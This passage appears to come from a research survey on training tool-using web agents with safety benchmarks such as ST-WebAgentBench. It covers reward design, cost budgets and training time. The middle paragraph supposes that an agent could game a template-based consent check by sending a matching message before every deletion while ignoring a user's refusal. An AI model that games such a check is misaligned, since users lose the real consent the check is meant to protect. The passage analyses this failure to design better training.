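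| Do and colleagues | 11 kinds of misbehavior | 1 for each kind that occurs, no limit | Programs and a language model | Scoring |

To train on one of the scored benchmarks, a designer would keep task success as the reward, return a cost when a violation occurs, and set a budget. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), by contrast, trains tool-using agents on a single combined reward from a language-model judge, so the agent has no separate limit to meet.

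Checks that work for scoring may fail in training, because an agent can learn to exploit them. In ST-WebAgentBench, a program decides whether the agent asked for consent by comparing its message with a template, and the simulated user always agrees. An agent trained with this check could learn to send a matching message before every deletion without learning to stop when the user says no. A designer would need a simulated user who sometimes refuses, and a cost for going ahead after a refusal.

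Training also takes many more episodes than scoring. Levy and colleagues' agents took about four minutes per task, so 10,000 training episodes run one after another would take about four weeks. The designer would also have to restore the website's data after every episode, or one agent's deletions would change the next agent's task.
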